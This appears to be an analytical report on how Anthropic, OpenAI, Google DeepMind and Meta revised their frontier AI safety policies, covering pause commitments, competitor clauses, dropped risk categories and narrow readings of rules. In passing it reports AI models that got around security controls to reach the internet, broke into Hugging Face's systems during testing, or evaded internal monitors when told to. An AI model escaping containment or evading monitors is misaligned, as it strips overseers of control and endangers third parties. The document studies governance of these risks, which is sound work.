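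Anthropic also redefined the threshold for AI research. The old policy had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic then had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. But it added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 replaced the two levels with a single threshold, which a model reaches if it could double the speed of AI progress, measured against the pace of 2018 to 2024. A new category for high-stakes sabotage partly overlaps with the old lower level, but Anthropic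 does not have to decide whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher before applying it.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the new AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. The policy requires no delay in a close race where at least one rival cannot make that argument, the case Anthropic thought likely enough to prepare for.

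In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Its Risk Reports must assess how dangerous its models are in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic concludes that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, but wants to continue because its models add little to that risk, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The report then needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its board. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide. The policy previously treated this argument about marginal risk as an emergency exception, but now makes it a regular option.

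The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them and promises to try not to lower a goal merely because the company missed it.

Anthropic kept much of its internal governance, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channels for reporting breaches and the promise not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. The board still has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

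### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic published three more versions between April and May. On 2 April, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit, which it could always have done without such a clause. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

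Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be still in force in December. In it, Anthropic goes slightly further on pausing and writes that, in cases the policy does not otherwise cover, it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close rivals have strong safeguards | The same, and "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
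| AI research threshold | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress |
| Threshold for new biological weapons | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme | Significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | Doing the work of scarce, world-leading specialists |
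| Security against state hackers | Required at the highest AI research level | Recommended to the industry | Recommended to the industry |
| Outside review of Risk Reports | No Risk Reports | Required if a model is highly capable and the public report omits important information | Also when the trust requests it |

Some of the later edits tightened the policy and others loosened it. The trust's new powers make the outside reviews more independent. But a model that gave a weapons team significant help without replacing its experts would have crossed February's biological threshold and might not cross July's. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it worries about. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees see the full text and the rest see a minimally redacted copy.

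The AI research threshold has become the most important definition in the policy, because the duty to delay and the automatic outside review both depend on it. In Anthropic's example of "double the rate of progress", developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, and it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen or would expect without significant help from AI, and automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

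Anthropic may be close to this threshold. In November, after reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which concerns AI capabilities as a whole and uses a different baseline. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would have to weigh such evidence. If they decided that the company had crossed the threshold, its remaining duty to delay would become relevant.

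### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic presented the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

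In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. After two and a half years of using the policy, it had found the evidence ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

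US policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth, in what Anthropic called an "anti-regulatory political climate". The company also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, but Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, and the protections it envisaged for them might need help from governments. It cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

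Ambiguous tests are a real problem, and critics of the companies often make the same point about the science. The security argument is less convincing, because RAND's remark concerns SL5, while Anthropic's recommendations name the less demanding SL4. The old exception already covered much of the collective action problem by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a reckless rival caught up. But to use it, Anthropic would have had to conclude that a particular competitor was endangering the world and say publicly how high the risk was. Version 3.0 lets the company continue without reaching any conclusion about a rival.

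The argument also assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes part of the opposing case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's models push other companies to move faster, a pause would slow those companies too, and would achieve more than Anthropic estimates. Nobody has good evidence on the size of this effect.

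### The pressure to find that a model is safe

Another reason for the rewrite was Karnofsky's point about the pressure to declare models safe. Such pressure could sway honest people.

Suppose that Anthropic's scientists test a new model and think there is a probability p, say 30 per cent, that it has crossed a threshold. If they wrongly declare that it has, the company spends C on safeguards it did not need. If they wrongly clear the model, the harm is H. Declaring that the model has crossed the threshold is the better choice if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(C + H).

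Suppose H is 9 units. If the filters are ready and declaring the model would only inconvenience some users, C might be 1. The company should then declare any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold, so it declares this one. Now suppose the safeguards are six months away, so that declaring the model means a six-month pause and C rises to 9. The cut-off rises to 50 per cent, and the company clears the same model on the same evidence. The bias is probably worse in practice, because Anthropic would bear the whole burden of a pause, while most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. A company that thought only of itself would therefore set H too low.

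The record fits this account reasonably well. When Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed its biological threshold in 2025, it applied ASL-3 as a precaution, which it could then do without great expense. In February 2026, it concluded that a model had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, but it prepared much of the safety report anyway. Neither case shows that anyone misread the evidence.

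Removing the pause commitment makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, so its Risk Reports may be franker. But such an admission no longer requires the company to fix the problem before continuing. It mostly produces information, which helps only if a government, a customer or the company's own leadership acts on it.

Another way to deal with the pressure is to let an outside evaluator decide whether to pause. An evaluator with access to the same tests would not lose revenue during a pause, so its cut-off would not rise with the cost of pausing. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports taking the decision away from the company at least as strongly as it supports dropping the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 recommends something like this for the whole industry, with third parties judging every developer's case for safety, but for now it leaves Anthropic's decisions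 with Anthropic.

### Criticism and defence

The simplest criticism is that Anthropic broke a promise, though in a narrow sense it did not, because it had always called the RSP a living document and it published the new text and its reasons. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping becomes hard. If the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, the people who relied on it had less protection than they thought. Some of them probably worked at Anthropic. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and for some of them that may well have been the commitment to pause.

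Another worry, raised by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding adequate measures in return. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this, since it credits its first RSP with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and a weaker policy might spread the same way. However, OpenAI did not need the excuse, since in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, it had added a clause allowing it to respond to rivals' lower standards.

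Critics also object that Anthropic now both chooses the goals in the Roadmap and decides whether it has met them. In April it reported that it had met two, one of which was to launch its research projects on security. Launching a project is much easier than making the weights secure, though Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the company or its trustees judged that the model was highly capable and that the public version of the report left out important information. In April the trustees gained the power to ask for a review regardless of the company's view, which partly answers the objection.

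Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but later became more positive. They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, even though these still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. Above all, they think it is "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. But they write that whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

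This defence is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. A pledge that nobody intends to keep is worse than none, since legislators may believe it and conclude that the companies will stop themselves. But outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic would have kept its promise. The company had met the only demanding requirement it had faced, ASL-3, and reported that the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards. It could also have kept part of the commitment, for instance by promising to pause if it lacked safeguards that it knew it could build, while admitting that it could make no promises about SL5.

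### Whether the change concerned regulation

The rewrite barely changed Anthropic's regulatory exposure under SB 53, because the company had already moved its legal commitments into the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic also kept the new RSP separate from those commitments, explaining in a footnote that the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that separate documents cover the term as SB 53 defines it.

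Other laws may matter a little more, since it is much harder to base a deception claim on a goal that the company labels non-binding than on a firm promise to pause. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added public investors to the people who might bring such a claim. Replacing the promise with a goal modestly reduces the company's legal exposure, but nothing in Anthropic's explanation or GovAI's analysis suggests that this was the purpose.

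Anthropic wrote that it could not hold itself to the strictest standards because no regulator was holding its competitors to them. The new policy recommends outside governance of all frontier developers, and Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to ask for more of it, although asking might be convenient for a company that had just dropped an unpopular commitment.

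The change could still affect regulation indirectly. SB 53 built on companies' voluntary practices, and Anthropic says its policy helped inform such laws. While the company with the strongest reputation for safety had a pause commitment, legislators who wanted to make one compulsory could cite it as existing industry practice. That argument is now harder to make. On the other hand, a company that openly admits it will not stop alone gives legislators a good reason to require every company to stop. Whatever effect the February 2026 decision has on later bills, competition explains it better than a wish to avoid the law.

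### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back new models in several ways. These measures differ in scope, but news reports tended to describe them as one.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

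The six-week delay in the headlines was to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, the first and largest stage of its training. Anthropic postponed it from November until at least January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks a substantial concession in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

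Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on later models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Outside evaluators also work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's.

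Defenders of the new RSP can point out that Anthropic paused the release even though it had no fixed duty to do so. The pause closely follows the logic of the old policy, since the models have to wait until the safeguard is good enough. Amodei described Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalise them over time. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", which is consistent with a policy that allows pauses without promising them.

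The same events weaken the explanation Anthropic gave in February. The company had argued that a developer which paused unilaterally would fall behind and leave the field to less careful ones, and then it paused unilaterally for at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Investors did not seem alarmed either, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. However, one day's trading is weak evidence, and rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend. The February argument no longer works against every pause, but it could still hold for SL4 or SL5, because the old rule might have required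 an open-ended pause, which would set a developer back much more than a short one.

Some critics doubt that the training delay achieves much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he says his model probably understates the effect slightly. He predicts a larger effect from the less publicised 14-day wait. If Anthropic applied it throughout the period of rapid progress he expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only how much the delay slows AI. Anthropic's stated aim was to secure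 the weights and improve alignment, and six weeks of work could help with that even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

Others asked whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and be about to spend the time refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a sham pause would be so serious that someone inside the company would expose it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also offers some protection against a sham pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, but considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for the systems it is trying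 to build.

Anthropic also decides when the pause ends, based on whether it is satisfied with its progress. The announcement gives no written standard for resuming training, whereas under the old RSP an outsider could have asked whether the company had met one. If Anthropic starts training in January with security that its own engineers consider too weak, it probably won't have broken the RSP or its compliance framework. The embedded evaluators may be the only people outside the company able to notice.

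## Competitor clauses and dropped risk categories at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a policy that takes account of what its rivals do. In April 2025, it added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework, a provision that lets a company change its safeguards according to what other companies do. In the same update, OpenAI stopped testing new models for their power to persuade, abolished its two lowest risk ratings and narrowed its testing of fine-tuned models.

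The first version, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical for each type of risk. OpenAI would not release a model rated above Medium or continue training one rated Critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only High and Critical, which describe what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and must halt further development of one rated Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

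### The conditions in OpenAI's clause

The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements for that type of risk, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

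OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival could raise the overall risk so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do little to reduce it. For example, if anyone can download a model and use it to learn how to make a pathogen, a filter on ChatGPT will not stop many attackers.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected outside reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Both blamed competition, and neither accused OpenAI of trying to avoid regulation.

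The conditions rule out some of what these critics feared. If every company followed the same clause, none could lower its safeguards below the others', because each would have to stay more protective than the least careful developer. But standards could still fall to just above that developer's. If a rival's filters stopped half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 55 per cent and remain "more protective", provided it judged that the added risk was not "meaningful", a term for which the framework gives no figure.

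A less noticed passage has none of these conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards from the start because a rival's are weak, and OpenAI might not have to announce this, since it would not have adjusted a requirement. The framework does not explain how the two passages fit together.

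The clause can reduce regulatory exposure when it is part of a legally binding framework, as it very probably was between January and May 2026. Because of the clause, California's Attorney General might have to dispute OpenAI's assessment of a competitor's model as well as show that OpenAI lacked a required safeguard. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far.

### Similar provisions at Google DeepMind and Meta

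*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), reports that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025 and that at least six of them considered competitors' models when judging risk. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Amazon's wording only implies it. The provisions differ in what a competitor's model can change.

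| Framework | What a rival's model can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards that OpenAI requires | A rival has a High or Critical model with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI meets its other conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended level of security | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical at all | The threat scenario would still occur without Meta's model |

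Google DeepMind added a competitor clause and later narrowed it. Its first framework did not mention competitors. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, which could have put the whole framework in doubt. It removed that sentence from version 3.0 in September 2025. Version 3.0, since replaced by version 3.1, still allowed Google DeepMind to adjust security levels and stated that some protections benefit society only if all the relevant companies provide them. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote do not include a promise to announce such an adjustment.

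Meta's first framework goes further, because the comparison is part of the threshold itself. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, each can say that the other's model would also make the catastrophe possible, so neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and Meta may well read its wording less literally.

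### How small increases add up

All these provisions rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Williams and colleagues consider it a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk. European transport regulation uses a version of it, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues object to using competitors as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company being allowed to relax its safety measures because another company had caused more deaths.

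This baseline is a problem because it rises with each release that adds risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI is 1 per cent, and that each company will release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. If every release raises the risk by the full tenth, the first takes it to 1.1 per cent, the second to 1.21 per cent, and the *n*th to 1% × 1.1ⁿ. Six companies that each release four models in a year would together raise the risk to 1% × 1.1²⁴, or almost 10 per cent. Every company would have kept to its rule, and no single release would have added as much as one percentage point. If the companies had instead compared the total risk after each release with the original 1 per cent, the second release would have broken the limit.

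OpenAI's capability thresholds avoid part of this problem. A model reaches High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot move the threshold. Rivals' releases can affect the outcome only later, when OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient, whereas under a literal reading of Meta's definition they can move the threshold itself.

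A company could object that risks do not add up in this way, since a terrorist who already has one dangerous model gains nothing from a second. This may be true for misuse, but only under conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt. The terrorist must know that the first model is dangerous and be able to switch to it easily, so a well-known product with weakened safeguards could be more dangerous than an obscure model. The two models must also be no more useful together than separately, which is unlikely according to the brief.

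The objection fails more clearly for other risks. The number of people who receive harmful medical advice depends on how many use an unsafe model, so a second unsafe model with its own users adds victims. The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If each model independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent with two models and about 5.9 per cent with six. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which would make the combined risk greater than the sum of the individual risks.

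Companies also struggle to judge each other's models. In May 2025, Anthropic could not say definitively whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and a competitor has much less information. Published test results may not be comparable, and companies keep some of their safeguards secret. Companies have occasionally tested one another's models, which helps, but a company that takes "rigorously confirm" seriously may still hardly ever be able to use such a clause. Commercial pressure may also make a company too ready to believe that its rivals are careless.

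Using a competitor clause could increase a company's legal exposure outside the safety laws. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a risk, adds protections and later weakens them will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Arguing that a rival's model would have caused the harm anyway may not help either, because courts in some jurisdictions have held several employers liable for a worker's asbestos disease even though no single employer could have prevented it.

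### The removal of persuasion

Under the first version of the framework, a model was Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Version 2 has no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's thresholds are far lower, at 50 people or $1 billion.

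OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It said it would instead set rules for its models' behaviour, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. In practice, a model's persuasive power would no longer delay its release, and OpenAI would look for abuse afterwards.

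Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, questioned whether the harm could be remedied, since a model that can talk people into almost anything can also talk them out of stopping it.

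An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change to Goldman and Kahn. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Persuasion is also not always harmful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

These are good reasons not to set a firm threshold for persuasion, but weaker reasons to leave it out entirely. Version 2 introduced "research categories" for risks that OpenAI could not yet measure well or that did not meet its criteria. Persuasion would have fitted in one of these categories, even though OpenAI said it would continue to study it elsewhere.

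Two other groups of risks did move into the research categories. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It moved long-range autonomy and the ability of models to copy themselves and survive on their own because it considered the threat models immature. Mowshowitz accepted the first change but not the second, arguing that autonomy was emerging too quickly for OpenAI to wait. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

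### Fewer levels and narrower tests

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, meaning that neither level required it to do anything. Mowshowitz acknowledged this argument but thought the levels were useful for comparing models and for noticing when danger was getting closer. When a model moved from Low to Medium, outsiders learned that its successor might reach High. OpenAI still promises to publish test results for major releases, so some of this information remains available, but not as a simple rating.

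Removing Medium also changed the test for release. Previously, OpenAI had to reduce the risk to a level it had named, but now it has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Mowshowitz called the new approach "a rather large retreat" on OpenAI's commitments, but thought the practical effect was much the same, since both versions allowed release once safeguards had reduced the danger. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged version 2 clearly better than version 1, with a more sensible structure and more attention to misaligned models inside the company, but noted that the sections on safeguards do not set a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

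The change to the testing of fine-tuned models received less attention. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of examples, such as laboratory protocols for growing viruses, and it can bring out abilities that the original model does not show. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that version 2 had dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned models for safety. Goldman and Kahn quoted him as writing that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy with the update overall, and noted that the law did not strictly require it.

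OpenAI says tests should reflect the access an attacker would have. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if it plans to release the weights. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model can also trigger a new assessment. This approach makes sense as long as outsiders can fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's own service, where the company can monitor them. It is less reassuring if someone steals the weights. OpenAI requires special security for models at High, but a model that seems to fall below High only because nobody fine-tuned it might not get that security.

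### The return of manipulation

Thirteen months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" in the compliance framework it published for SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The most likely reason is the European code, which covers large-scale manipulation and so very probably requires companies that follow it to assess that risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation.

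The European rules could easily have turned out differently. Goldman and Kahn reported that when OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft of the code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

This is a fairly good example of regulation bringing back a subject that a voluntary policy had dropped, although the code is also voluntary. But the first Preparedness Framework set four levels for persuasion and barred the release of any model above Medium, while the compliance framework has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to examine the risk but has set no level of ability that would require specific safeguards.

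It is less clear whether the code restricts competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues think it permits companies to compare their security with that of openly available models. They could not tell whether it permits the same comparison for other safeguards, such as filters against misuse.

### The training pause and the promised rewrite

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not manage to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber risk,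 according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Astra was one reason. Another was that a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

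OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on its more capable models, and for evaluations of those models that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards across training and release.

OpenAI went ahead with Astra without waiting for the new version. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, and released it two days later. OpenAI justified the release by citing its own safeguards rather than the weakness of a competitor's. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, and further filters and monitoring were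 meant to catch what it missed. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but the framework sets no figure for this, so outsiders have no agreed standard for checking that conclusion.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt development at Critical. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply until it had rated Astra Critical, and that by then it had put the necessary safeguards in place. A more cautious reading is that the rule applied from 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out that level. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in blog posts and a system card while it was developing them, so nobody could compare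 them with a Critical standard published in advance.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework, so it is too soon to call it stricter or looser. The company's practice has become stricter, at least on paper. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Version 2 contains no such general requirement. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but did not say whether this was the promised rewrite. Until it codifies them, OpenAI could relax these practices without amending the Preparedness Framework.

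OpenAI may also have changed who does this work. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

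## Narrow readings of safety rules when a model is released

A company can leave a safety rule unchanged and decide that it does not apply to the model it is about to release. It might argue that the rule has a further condition, that the rule does not cover that kind of product, or that the release is only an experiment. Nobody outside the company has to approve such a reading in advance. A narrow reading is also harder to spot than an amendment, because there is no new text to compare with the old.

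| Release | Rule in dispute | The company's reading | US law on safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Publish a safety report for significant new models | The release was experimental | None |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Publish a safety report for significant new models | It was not a frontier model | None |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Release only if dishonest less than half the time on MASK | The limit did not apply to a coding model | None |
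| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment at High for cybersecurity | They are needed only if the model also has long-range autonomy | SB 53 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Evaluations of the underlying model still applied | SB 53 |

### The rule that OpenAI called ambiguous

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code with little supervision, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting important software flaws automatically.

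OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity capability, but could not rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. The most realistic test requires a model to plan and carry out attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight.

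When a model is rated High for cybersecurity, the framework requires security controls against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse by customers. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. If it is also good at hacking, it might disable the monitoring or break out of the restricted environment meant to contain it.

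The disputed rule therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model more than its sale to customers. OpenAI's staff used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, according to a company statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026).

OpenAI did not claim to have met the High standard against misalignment. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but asynchronously, so the monitoring did not block an action while the model was taking it. The company acknowledged that this fell short of what a formal report on safeguards for internal use would need.

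In a note in the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

### Testing the two readings

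For each capability threshold, the table in OpenAI's framework lists the associated risk in one column and the safeguards in the next. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column for High cybersecurity, where OpenAI explains that a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

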